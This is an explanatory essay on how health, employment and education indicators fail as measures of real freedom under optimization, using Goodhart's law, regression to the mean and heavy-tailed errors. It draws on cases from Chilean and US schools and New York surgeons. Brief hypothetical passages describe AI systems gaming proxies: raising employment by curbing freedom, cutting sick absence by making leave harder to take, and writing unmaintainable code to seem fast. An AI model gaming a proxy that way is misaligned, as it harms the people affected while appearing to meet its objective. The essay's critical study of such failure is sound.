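# How health, employment and education indicators fail as measures of real freedom when they are optimized

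## Functionings, real freedom and the indicators that stand in for them

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going and how well a society treats its members. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s because he thought theories concerned only with people's goods or only with their happiness left out what a person is actually able to do and to be. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair may own as much as her neighbour but be unable to enter half the buildings in town, and she also has to pay for the wheelchair. If she is cheerful anyway, a measure of happiness will not show these disadvantages. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on the approach.

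Governments and development agencies adopted much of Sen's vocabulary, but the figures they collect mostly just record whether people are alive, in work or in school. These figures are useful, though trying to raise them could do harm. An official who picks the best of ten job programmes by the share of participants who are in work afterwards probably does little harm, but a powerful AI system told to maximize a country's employment rate might do a lot, because it could find ways to raise the rate that leave people less free than before.

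### What people do and what they could do

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, employed or able to read. A person's capability is the set of functionings she could achieve if she chose to. Sen wrote in 1987, "A functioning is an achievement, whereas a capability is the ability to achieve" (quoted in Ingrid Robeyns, *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, 2017). Sen originally used "capability" for the whole set, but Nussbaum and many later writers call each option a capability.

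Capability is also called real freedom, as opposed to freedom on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a voter who has no transport and lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station. She has the right to vote but no real freedom to do so. A voter who lives next door to the polling station but stays at home has the real freedom to vote, but does not achieve the functioning of voting.

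Real freedom also depends on which options a person can combine. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a poor single parent can either take a job with long hours and a long commute or stay at home and look after her children properly, but she can't do both. A survey with separate questions about work and childcare would record both options as available to her.

Functioning and freedom can differ in every area where agencies collect figures. In health, two people in their thirties may both be perfectly well today but have very different prospects of staying well, because one lives near a free clinic and the other lives a day's travel from any doctor. People with the same bad outcome can also differ in freedom, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, which contrasts fasting with starving. In employment, two women in the same cleaning job both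 count as employed, even if one turned down a college place to take it and the other would have lost her benefits if she had refused.

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) imagine a law that makes school compulsory until eighteen. The law may help girls much less than its drafters hoped if their neighbourhoods disapprove of girls' schooling, and it may also do little for children who live where geography makes any school hard to reach. Capability scholars call such circumstances conversion factors, which are features of a person, a society or a place that determine how much a person can do with what she has.

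Freedom also comes in degrees. Robeyns describes an equally talented man and woman who both want professional success. In a liberal society both may have the option, but he is more likely to succeed if he tries. Robeyns calls this chance of success the robustness of a capability, and counting who holds which job does not measure it directly.

### Why agencies count functionings

The measurement problem is easiest to see in symbols. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's own notation. A person can choose among bundles of resources x and among ways of using them f. Her choice gives her a list of functionings

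b = f(x; s, c),

where s stands for the conditions of her society and c for her own characteristics, such as her eyesight or the strength of her legs. Her freedom, Q, is the collection of every list b that she could reach by some choice of x and f. A census taker who knocks on her door writes down one b. The rest of Q consists of things that didn't happen, and they leave little trace in anybody's data. Two people with the same b can have a large Q and a tiny one.

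Many researchers concluded that the approach was hard to put into practice, since nobody can list the contents of Q. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, reply that most welfare statistics are only indicators anyway, so the fair question is whether some statistics can indicate how large Q is. They find five kinds of survey question that might do it:

- questions about outside opportunities;
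- questions about personal abilities;
- questions about constraints;
- questions that ask what people do and then why;
- questions about things that everyone can be assumed to avoid if they can, such as violent assault.

Household surveys already include questions such as whether a person has the use of a car when she needs one. But the answers are self-reported, and collecting them requires a survey. Functionings are "almost always easier" to observe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, so agencies mostly observe those.

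Using functionings to stand in for real freedom is often reasonable. Robeyns reports a rule of thumb for comparing groups, which is to treat a gap in functionings as a gap in capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why the groups would choose differently. If children in one district die young more often than children in the next, their families' preferences are not a plausible explanation. The rule is less reliable for employment, because people differ in how much paid work they want.

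There are also areas where the functioning is the right thing to promote. Small children can't yet choose, so adults owe them actual nourishment and health. Vaccination is a less obvious case, because one child's freedom from measles depends on enough other families vaccinating. A health service that raises the vaccination rate therefore raises freedom too. Any general warning against functioning indicators has to allow for these cases.

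The convenience has had a drawback, though. The development economist Sabina Alkire complained that the first World Bank documents on poverty reduction strategies used "capabilities" to mean health and education, and wrote that "freedom had vanished".

Four indicators do a large share of the work in these areas, and each has its own blind spots.

| Indicator | What it records | What it leaves out about freedom |
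|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | The average length of life that current death rates imply | What people are able to do with those years; whether they could get care, or refuse it |
| Employment rate | The share of working-age people who have paid work | Whether they could have turned the job down, studied or cared for a relative instead |
| Years of schooling | Time spent enrolled | Whether pupils learned anything, and whether they can use it afterwards |
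| Test scores | Performance in the examined subjects on the day | Abilities outside the test; the paths open to a pupil once she has passed |

The employment rate counts people as employed if they worked for even one hour during a short reference period, according to the definition in IndexMundi's *IBRD only*, a page of estimates from the International Labour Organization. A student with a single bar shift therefore adds as much to the total as a full-time engineer. The rate also misses many women who don't think of their work as employment, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *employment to population ratio* (2025), which add that a lower ratio can be a good sign, especially among the young, if more of them are studying. Freedom can therefore rise while the indicator falls, even when no one is trying to manipulate it.

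### Goodhart's law and four ways to fail

An imperfect indicator does limited damage while people use it only to describe. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, stated what happens when they use it to steer: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

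Goodhart's own wording is the more careful of the two. He claims only that an observed relationship between quantities tends to collapse once people put pressure on it. He doesn't specify the mechanism or how much pressure it takes.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expand a list that Garrabrant drew up in 2017 and distinguish four mechanisms behind the law.

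In regressional failure, selecting for high scores also selects for error, so actual results on the goal are worse than the scores suggest. If a ministry ranks two hundred small clinics by last year's survival rate, many of the clinics at the top will have been lucky.

In extremal failure, someone pushes the indicator to values where its observed relation to the goal no longer holds. A rise in the employment rate from 55 to 70 per cent may well mean that more people can find work, but a rate of 98 per cent would have to include many people who would rather be studying, raising children or retired.

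In causal failure, an intervention raises the indicator without advancing the goal. A teacher who drills a class in the format of a reading test can raise its scores without making anyone a better reader.

In adversarial failure, people or agents exploit the use of an indicator to serve their own aims. A job programme that earns a bonus for each placement can enrol people who would have found work anyway.

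Manheim and Garrabrant stress that these often occur together. Telling them apart still matters because they call for different remedies. A second year of data would expose most of the lucky clinics but do nothing about the drilled class.

### Selection, intervention and some notation

Selection means picking the options that score highest on the indicator without changing them, as when a foundation reads the results of a hundred existing job programmes and funds the best five. Intervention means changing the world so that the indicator rises, as when the foundation redesigns the programmes to raise their scores.

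Regressional and extremal failure can both arise from selection alone. Causal failure requires an intervention, and it can occur even when the original data contain no mistakes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner with a good model of wind speeds uses it to put up a great many windmills, then finds that the windmills have changed the wind. In practice, selecting and intervening quickly become hard to separate. Once the job programmes learn how the foundation chooses, they will change what they do, and in the next round the foundation will be choosing among options already altered with the indicator in mind.

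El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the relation between indicator and goal as

M = G + ξ.

M is the indicator, G is the goal (here, people's real freedom in the area concerned) and ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the discrepancy between them. If a programme truly widens its participants' options by six points on some scale and scores nine, then ξ is three. How good an indicator is depends on the spread of ξ compared with the spread of G. Write ε for the ratio of the two standard deviations. If ξ is independent of G, the correlation between indicator and goal is

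ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

A correlation of 0.9 would be high for most social statistics, but it still gives an ε of about 0.48, so the typical error is about half the size of the typical real difference between options.

The selected fraction, α, is the share of options that the chooser keeps. Funding the best five programmes out of a hundred gives α = 0.05. Often the chooser keeps only the best of n options, so α = 1/n. A smaller α, or a larger n, means greater optimization strength, which pushes the indicator further above its ordinary values.

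When optimization only selects among existing options, its strength grows slowly with the number of options. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten options lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Intervention is not limited in this way, because someone who can rewrite the benefit rules or the exam may reach values that no existing option has.

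The equation deserves some suspicion when G is freedom, because freedom has no natural unit and subtracting it from an employment rate is only a convenience. A deeper problem is that El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that ξ is independent of G, and there is a specific reason to doubt this for functionings. Suppose a government cuts off the benefits of anyone who refuses a job, and employment rises by three points while people's freedom over their working lives falls by two. Then ξ has grown by five, and two of those five points come from the loss of freedom.

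### The argument against maximizing functionings

How much these failures matter depends, for Manheim and Garrabrant, on how much power goes into optimizing the indicator, which is why they think the subject is especially critical for AI. Applied to functionings, the argument runs like this:

1. Indicators of functioning track real freedom imperfectly.
2. Mild optimization stays in the range of values where people observed the link between indicator and freedom, so what it loses is mostly noise.
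3. Strong optimization leaves that range.
4. Outside the range the link breaks or reverses.
5. So nobody should tell a powerful optimizer to maximize such an indicator.

Few people dispute that the indicators are imperfect. It is less certain that optimizing them mildly is safe. This is plausible when someone uses an indicator to select among existing options, but an intervention can go wrong at any strength. A week of test drilling fails for the same reason as a year of it, even if every score stays within the ordinary range.

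Whether strong optimization pushes an indicator beyond its observed range depends on what the optimizer can do and on the indicator itself. An optimizer that only chooses among existing programmes may never push it that far, however many it compares. An employment rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, while years of schooling have no obvious ceiling.

The phrase "breaks or reverses" covers two quite different outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the indicator is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. In their model, which one holds depends on how common very large values of ξ are. If the link only breaks, a powerful optimizer ends up wasting effort, but people keep the freedom they gained earlier. That would be a reason to stop early, but a rather weak reason never to start. If the link reverses, further optimization removes the freedom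 gained earlier and may leave people with less than they had at the start.

Even so, the premises about indicators do not establish the conclusion on their own. The argument also needs a premise about the alternatives, since ministries already try to improve these same figures and an AI system would need some objective.

### A proposal to make flourishing the objective

In August 2026, two researchers at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and a co-author at the advisory firm WTW proposed making human flourishing "a governing objective function for AI systems" (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026). Their proposal, in *Optimising for Flourishing*, is close to what the argument rules out. They define flourishing to include health, agency and the capacity to live lives that people "have reason to value", Sen's phrase. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary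 well-being and suggest indicators for each, including healthy life expectancy and unemployment. An AI system would then maximize a weighted sum of flourishing and the usual targets, such as profit or output. The weight on flourishing would approach one as AI makes goods abundant.

The same authors are careful about how far their measure can go. They offer it "not as a ready-made universal reward function", and they say plainly that nobody has yet calibrated its weights or tried it in the field. They also want safeguards. A firm should ordinarily scale up an AI project only under these conditions:

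- its overall effect on flourishing is positive;
- no important dimension falls below an agreed floor;
- no group suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other weights and measures;
- no feasible alternative does better.

In their invented example, an AI system raises a company's output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, while the workers lose autonomy and financial security. The project doesn't pass, and the company has to redesign it.

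The weighted sum does not fit well with the safeguards, which have people look at the figures and decide, because it gives a machine the job of raising those figures. The argument about strong optimization applies when a machine has that job. London and Heidari were more cautious about their own formal model of capabilities. They state that they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with it, and they expect both ethical and technical trouble for anyone who tries.

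Ruan and colleagues start from a survey in which people describe their own lives. They judge it too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly, so they add healthcare records, workforce analytics and other data that a firm can follow in real time. They note that a change in sickness absence is ambiguous, because more absence can mean worse conditions or better access. An AI system rewarded for lower absence could earn that reward by making workers healthier or by making sick leave harder to take.

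## Regressional failure: selecting on a noisy indicator

The second premise of the argument against maximizing functionings is that most of the loss from mild optimization comes from noise. How much noise an optimizer picks up depends on the size of the errors in its indicator. A short calculation gives the amount in the simplest case, where the errors are normally distributed, as Manheim and Garrabrant assume in their model of regressional failure.

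### How a high score divides into goal and error

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and measure each from its average, so that an ordinary job programme has a goal of zero and an error of zero. Now a programme scores m. It may be good, or lucky, or a bit of both. The probability that its true value is g, and that luck supplied the remaining m − g, is proportional to

exp(−g²/2Var(G) − (m − g)²/2Var(ξ)),

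where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This expression is largest where g/Var(G) = (m − g)/Var(ξ), so goal and error share the score in proportion to their variances. The possible true values also follow a normal distribution around that point, which makes the most probable value the average one too:

E[G | M = m] = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) × m.

The fraction in front of m is ρ², the square of the correlation between indicator and goal.

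If the correlation between the indicator and the goal is 0.8, a programme that scores two standard deviations above average on the indicator will be, on average, 1.6 standard deviations above average on the goal. If the indicator has a standard deviation of 10 points, the goal has one of 8 and the error one of 6 (since 64 + 36 = 100). The programme is then 20 points above average on the indicator, and on average 12.8 of those points are real and 7.2, or 36 per cent, are error.

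That percentage doesn't depend on m. With the same indicator, the best of ten programmes scores about 15 points above average, of which about 10 are real. The best of a thousand scores about 32, with 21 real, and the best of a million about 49, with 31 real. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, derive the same constant split for an optimizer that picks the best of N candidates. They call the error part "pure gaming", which is misleading because the error in their model is independent noise, not manipulation.

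The second premise therefore needs correcting. Noise does explain the shortfall when someone selects within the ordinary range. But the best of ten and the best of a million contain the same proportion of noise, so mild optimization does not exploit it more than strong optimization does. Noise is also not usually most of the gain, because it exceeds half only when ρ² is below one half, a correlation below about 0.71.

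The error in points does grow with the strength of selection, from about 5.5 for the best of ten to 17.5 for the best of a million. A ministry that searches through more programmes will overestimate its winner by more, but will still end up with a better programme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, similarly cautions that the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law do not imply that stronger optimization always makes the target worse. If strong optimization is more dangerous than mild optimization, something other than ordinary noise must be the cause. One possible cause is error with a heavier tail than the goal, which can make further selection useless or harmful, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains.

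### One hundred equal job-training providers

Now suppose a ministry pays 100 job-training providers, each with 50 clients, and all of them are equally good. Every client of every provider has a 60 per cent chance of finding work. The placement rate of a single provider still varies by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. The best of a hundred draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top provider will report a placement rate of about 77 per cent. The bottom one will report a little over 40.

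If the ministry gives the top provider a prize and the bottom one a warning, both can expect a rate of 60 per cent next year. The prize will seem to have harmed performance and the warning to have improved it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After an extreme score, the next score tends to be closer to the average because the luck behind the first is unlikely to recur. Evans (2025), in *League tables*, gives a similar warning, using a simulation that ranks 15 practitioners who all have the same recovery rate of 55 per cent.

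Real providers differ. Suppose their true placement rates have a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and treat luck as equally large for all of them. If the ministry chooses the provider with the highest observed rate out of a hundred, the true rate it can expect from that provider depends on how many clients each provider has.

| Clients per provider | Rate the top provider reports | Its true rate, on average | Share of its lead that is real |
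|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 67% | 34% |
| 200 | 75% | 70% | 68% |
| 500 | 74% | 71% | 84% |

As the number of clients per provider rises, the top score falls, but the top-scoring provider's true rate rises. With 50 clients each, most of the winner's lead is luck. The ministry still does better than it would by choosing at random, because it gets a provider with a true rate of 67 per cent instead of 60.

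### Chile's 900 schools

Regression to the mean can make a programme look much more effective than it is. In 1990 Chile began P-900, a programme for about 900 of its lowest-scoring schools. The government chose them mainly by their fourth-grade test averages in 1988, with a separate cut-off for each of 13 regions. The schools got building repairs, textbooks, training for teachers and after-school tutoring. Scores in these schools then rose faster than elsewhere, and many observers praised the programme.

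Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores*, first repeated the usual comparison. They subtracted the rise in scores at other schools from the rise at P-900 schools and found an apparent effect of 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. They then ran the same comparison for an imaginary programme. They took 1,565 schools with scores for both 1984 and 1988 and labelled the lowest-scoring 20 per cent in 1984 as "treated". The imaginary programme appeared to raise mathematics scores by 3.5 points, almost exactly the apparent effect of P-900 from 1988 to 1992.

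The scores over time also suggest that many of the schools that joined P-900 had a bad year in 1988, when the government chose them. As a group, the P-900 schools were about 10 points behind the others in 1984, about 14 behind in 1988, and about 10 behind again in 1990.

To remove the effect of luck, the economists compared schools just below a cut-off with schools just above it. Both groups had been about equally unlucky in 1988, but only the schools below the cut-off were eligible for help. This comparison showed no effect by 1990 and a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations by 1992. The programme worked, but far less well than people had thought. There may have been no early effect because one year was too short, or because the government did not add tutoring and teacher training until 1992.

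Noise also affected which schools got the help. Chay and colleagues took 3,535 schools with scores for 1990, 1992, 1994 and 1996 and counted how often each fell in the bottom fifth. If the ranking had depended only on lasting quality, the same 20 per cent would have been in the bottom fifth every time. In a pure lottery, 0.2 per cent would have been there all four times and 41 per cent never. The actual counts were closer to what a lottery would produce, especially for small schools. P-900 was meant for poor children, but some places went to small schools that served better-off pupils and had had a bad year.

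### Why small schools come top and bottom

Around 2000, American states were building much larger systems of rewards and sanctions on schools' average test scores. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) examined how reliable those averages were, mostly with data from North Carolina. The median American elementary school had 69 pupils in a grade, and differences between schools accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in pupils' scores. For a school of that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for one year's average ran from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools.

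North Carolina gave special recognition each year to the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most since the previous spring. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, against 1.2 per cent of the largest tenth. Mean gains did not differ significantly by school size, but the variance of those gains was more than four times as large among the smallest schools. Nearly all the schools the state singled out for intervention were also small.

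Luck accounts for only part of a school's score, and how much depends heavily on which score the state uses. Kane and Staiger estimated luck's share from how closely a school's scores resemble each other from year to year. This works because one-off luck disappears after a year, while lasting differences between schools fade slowly as staff and teaching change.

| Measure of a school | Share of variance that does not last, smallest fifth of schools | Same share, largest fifth |
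|---|---|---|
| Average score in one year | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain of the same pupils over a year | 56% | 34% |
| Change in the average score from one year to the next | More than 80% | More than 60% |

By the formula for normal errors, these figures imply that if a state picks the small school with the largest average gain, that school will on average lose a little over half of its lead the following year. The most improved small school will on average lose over 80 per cent of its lead. Noise therefore accounts for most of the lead in both cases, and its share would be the same whether the state chose from ten schools or ten thousand.

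Early versions of the federal No Child Left Behind Act ignored this by requiring schools to improve in mathematics and reading every year or face sanctions. In North Carolina, the share of pupils proficient in mathematics rose from 55 to 70 per cent between 1994 and 1999, and reading improved too. Yet fewer than 2 per cent of the state's schools improved in both subjects for five years running. Congress changed the rule after an analysis showed that nearly every school in the country would have failed it at least once in five years.

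### Ranking surgeons and colleges

Health officials have the same difficulty with death rates. In *League tables and their limitations* (1996), the statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reanalysed New York State's published figures on named heart surgeons. They took the first 17 of the 87 surgeons on the list. These surgeons' death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill their patients were, ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent, compared with a state average of 3.0 per cent.

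The choice between those two surgeons is less clear than their death rates suggest. The surgeon with the highest rate had lost 13 patients in 222 operations, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 2.9 to 9.3 per cent. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter worked out how uncertain each surgeon's rank was, they could place only five of the 17 confidently in the upper or lower half. Other researchers had noticed that 46 per cent of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, and had blamed the adjustment for patients' illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought that so much movement was inevitable in any ranking of people who perform about equally well.

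They found a similar pattern in education, using the A-level results of 21,654 students at 325 English schools and colleges. After allowing for the students' earlier exam results, they could not tell the two institutions apart in about two thirds of all pairs. They concluded that a ranking can be used to find a few institutions at the extremes that deserve a closer look, but not to judge any one of them.

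### Shrinkage

The usual remedy for noise is shrinkage, which means pulling each score towards the average before using it. The formula for the expected goal does this by multiplying the score's distance from the average by the share of variance that is real. In the job-training example, a provider with 50 clients and a placement rate of 80 per cent is 20 points above the average of 60 per cent. About 34 per cent of the variance is real for a provider of that size, so its shrunken rate is about 67 per cent.

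Shrinkage corrects the forecasts, but it can change the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. A provider that places 74 per cent of 500 clients keeps 84 per cent of its lead over the average, which gives it a shrunken rate of about 72 per cent. This is higher than the shrunken rate of the small provider that reported 80 per cent. A government that funds the highest raw score would therefore choose the small provider, even though the larger one has the higher expected rate.

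Shrinkage improves predictions. Kane and Staiger (2001), in *Improving School Accountability Measures*, found that shrunken estimates predicted schools' later performance much better than a single year's average did. Their 2002 article reports that the best weighted average of several years more than doubled the share of later variation they could predict, and that a plain average of past scores usually achieved more than half of that improvement. Of the 17 New York surgeons, three had death rates that clearly differed from the state average before shrinkage, and only one did afterward.

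Shrinkage is right on average, but it can be unfair to small institutions that really are exceptional. A brilliant provider with 50 clients will look fairly ordinary after shrinkage and will need years of results to prove otherwise.

A simpler precaution is to hold back some data. A ministry can choose its programmes using one year's results and forecast their performance from the next year's. Luck in the second year didn't affect the choice, so it doesn't inflate the forecast.

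### Errors that more data will not remove

The errors discussed so far are due to luck. Enough years of data would remove them, but more clients or pupils would remove only some. In a second paper from the same year, Kane and Staiger (2002) distinguish chance differences in which pupils are in a grade from one-time events such as a flu season or a dog barking outside on the day of the test. Testing more pupils reduces the first kind of error but not error from an event that affects them all. More years of data reduce both.

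The gap between a functioning and real freedom persists from year to year, unlike luck. Suppose two providers in different towns have clients with equally good job offers open to them. Many of the first provider's clients have decided to stay at home with young children, while most of the second's want paid work as soon as possible. The first provider will report fewer placements every year, although its clients are no less free.

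It helps to split the discrepancy into two parts,

ξ = d + e,

where d is the lasting part, which comes from people's choices and circumstances, and e is luck. Suppose that d has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the same as the true differences between providers. With 500 clients each, the real share of a provider's lead falls from 84 to about 46 per cent. With infinitely many clients it would rise only to 50 per cent.

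Shrinkage can make this harder to notice, because Kane and Staiger's method treats whatever persists from year to year as the signal, and the clients' preference for staying at home persists. Kane and Staiger see the problem in their own figures, where average test scores are fairly stable but much of that stability may come from the kinds of families a school serves. Measuring pupils' gains removes part of this bias but is much noisier. Mizala, Romaguera and Urquiola (2007), in *Socioeconomic status or noise?*, found a stark trade-off of this kind in Chilean data for 1997 to 2004, where school rankings tended to reflect either the pupils' social background or chance.

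Robeyns's rule of thumb for comparing groups amounts to assuming that d has the same average in each group. Where that assumption is doubtful, as it is for employment, a larger survey will not make it safer.

The economist Jaya Krishnakumar has tried to estimate capability itself from several functionings. *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* (Krishnakumar 2007) treats each dimension of capability as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects several measurable things. *Estimating Basic Capabilities* (Krishnakumar and Ballon 2008) applies a model of this type to Bolivian data to estimate children's capabilities in knowledge and living conditions.

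In its simplest form, such a model writes each functioning as

yⱼ = λⱼG + eⱼ.

Here yⱼ might be a child's school attendance, her reading or her progress through the grades, and λⱼ is the strength of its link to her underlying capability G. If the errors are independent, the functionings are correlated only because they share G. With three or more functionings, a researcher can use these correlations to estimate each λⱼ and then G for each child. A child who reads well and is in the right grade but missed school in the week of the survey will still get a high estimate.

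This improves on any single indicator because errors that affect only one functioning partly cancel out. But the model assumes that errors in different functionings are unrelated. If a family decides against schooling, attendance, reading and grade will all be low together, and the model will count the decision as a lack of capability. Adding the family's income and the distance to school as causes of G helps, but the model still needs information beyond functionings to distinguish an option the family lacked from one it declined.

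No survey records people's true capability sets, which is why people need such estimates and also why the estimates are hard to check. In *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models* (2016), Krishnakumar and Chávez-Juárez therefore simulated a society in which people had different capability sets and made different choices from them. They then fitted a latent-variable model using only the data that a survey would record, to see how well it recovered the sets. A test like this can show that a method works in the simulated society, but not how closely people's choices follow their options in Bolivia.

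### Is this a failure at all?

In his original 2017 list, Garrabrant called regressional failure by far the most benign of the four. If ordinary noise is the only problem and the scores are about equally noisy, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and people merely expect too much of it. Manheim and Garrabrant also call it the most fundamental of the effects, because every inexact indicator has it.

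*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests reserving the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable, which would exclude regressional failure. In its basketball example, height is an imperfect guide to ability, so the tallest person won't be the best player. But if taller people are better on average all the way up, height is as good a guide at the top as anywhere else. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, and this one still holds. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had since drawn a clearer connection to the way "tails come apart", meaning that even when two quantities are highly correlated, the top scorers on one are usually not the top scorers on the other.

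The critic is mostly right under the normal model. Each extra point on the indicator predicts the same average gain in the goal at the top as in the middle. But with an overall correlation of 0.8, the correlation among the top 5 per cent of scorers is only about 0.44. It falls because their scores are so close together, which makes the indicator a poor guide for choosing between them.

Regressional failure can still cost money and do harm when people compare a selected score with something that wasn't selected in the same way. Suppose a ministry will pay for a new job-training provider only if it places at least 15 percentage points more clients than the average one. With 50 clients per provider, the top scorer among a hundred appears to beat the average by 21 points, but its true advantage is on average only 7. The ministry chose well among the hundred, but it should not have paid for any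 of them, because the expected advantage was below its 15-point threshold. Chile's officials faced a similar problem when they judged P-900 by how much its schools had recovered.

The meaning of "regressional failure" has also begun to shift. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, define it as a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure. Their example is an AI agent that, under hard optimization, responds to a programmer's request to "make it fast" with code that nobody can maintain. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the four types as separating "benign proxy drift" from optimization that targets the gap between indicator and goal, and adds that the gap widens with pressure. In the normal model, the gap widens in points but not as a share of the gain, and the underlying relationship between indicator and goal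 stays the same.

Under the looser definition, more data no longer helps, because the unmaintainable code would be just as fast and just as hard to maintain in every further test.

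## When rare large errors dominate the best scores

Noise accounts for a constant share of a top scorer's lead only if the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors hardly ever occur. Real records also contain errors many times larger than usual, such as when a clerk types an extra zero or a clinic makes up its figures. These errors can be too rare to affect the correlation between an indicator and its goal much, yet still determine which options score highest.

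### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average. Adult height has a light tail, because large values become rare so fast that nobody is three times as tall as average. Social media follower counts have a heavy tail, because a few accounts have many thousands of times as many followers as a typical one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function e^(−tx) with t above zero.

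A power law is the usual example of a heavy-tailed distribution. If the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, doubling x divides that probability by eight, however large x already is. Under a normal distribution, going from four standard deviations above the mean to eight divides the probability by about 50 billion.

The likely explanation of an extreme total depends on how its parts are distributed. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives two examples. If a random group of people has a high average height, probably everyone in it is tall, but if it has a high average number of followers, probably one member is famous. If two independent quantities add up to 10 and both follow a standard normal distribution, a split of 5 and 5 is about nine million times as likely as a split of 9 and 1. If both instead have a probability density that falls as x⁻⁴, the split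 of 9 and 1 is about 60 times as likely as the even one. With exponential distributions every split is equally likely, so the exponential is the border between the two patterns.

An indicator's score is the sum of the goal's true value and an error. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, an extreme score most likely combines an ordinary goal value with an extreme error. Cunningham gives the example of an online experiment, where a measured improvement of 2 per cent is persuasive, but one of 50 per cent suggests that somebody set up the experiment wrongly.

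### What harder selection does to the goal

Suppose a chooser keeps every option that scores at least m. An option with goal g survives if its error is at least m − g. If G and ξ are independent, the frequency of g among the survivors is therefore proportional to

f(g) × P(ξ ≥ m − g),

where f(g) is its frequency among all options. Selection favours good options only to the extent that the second factor is larger for them.

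Suppose an excellent option has g = 1 and a useless one has g = 0. With normal errors, the excellent option's chance of surviving, relative to the useless one's, grows without limit as m rises. With exponential errors, this ratio stays the same because raising m shrinks both chances by the same factor. If the probability of an error larger than a given size falls with the cube of that size, the excellent option is 8 times as likely to survive at m = 2, but only 1.4 times as likely at m = 10 and 1.03 times as likely at m = 100, where the chooser is selecting almost entirely on error.

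The table applies this to a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The correlation between indicator and goal is 0.9 in every column.

| Share of options kept | Average goal, normal errors | Average goal, exponential errors | Average goal, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 12% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
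| 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| One in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Someone who kept the top-scoring eighth of the options could hardly tell the three kinds of error apart, but keeping only the top one in ten thousand would yield an excellent option with one kind of error and a nearly random one with another. This is a version of the claim that mild optimization is safe and strong optimization is not. Here it holds even if nobody intervenes and the indicator keeps working the same way.

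El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for each column or a close variant of it. When goal and error are both normal, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets harder, and the correlation between goal and score among the top scorers falls to zero extremely slowly. If it is 0.9 overall, it is still 0.54 among the top 1 per cent and 0.36 among the top one in a million. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent of the goal and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, then the expected goal grows without limit as selection gets harder.

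When the goal is bounded and the errors are exponential, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a plateau, which begins at about the top 14 per cent in the table. Among cases above that point, the indicator has no correlation with the goal, so further selection neither helps nor harms the goal.

When the goal is bounded and errors follow a power law, the correlation between goal and score turns negative among the top scorers. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cut-off, and under a power law, options that need a larger error also tend to overshoot by more. If the density of errors falls as x⁻⁴ and the cut-off is 2, an option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 2 and scores 3 on average when it reaches the cut-off. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 1 and scores 2.5 on average when it does. The worse option therefore tends to rank higher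 among those that reach the cut-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can fall to about −0.5 when the ordinary noise is very small. Under still stricter selection, the correlation returns to zero and the goal returns to its average.

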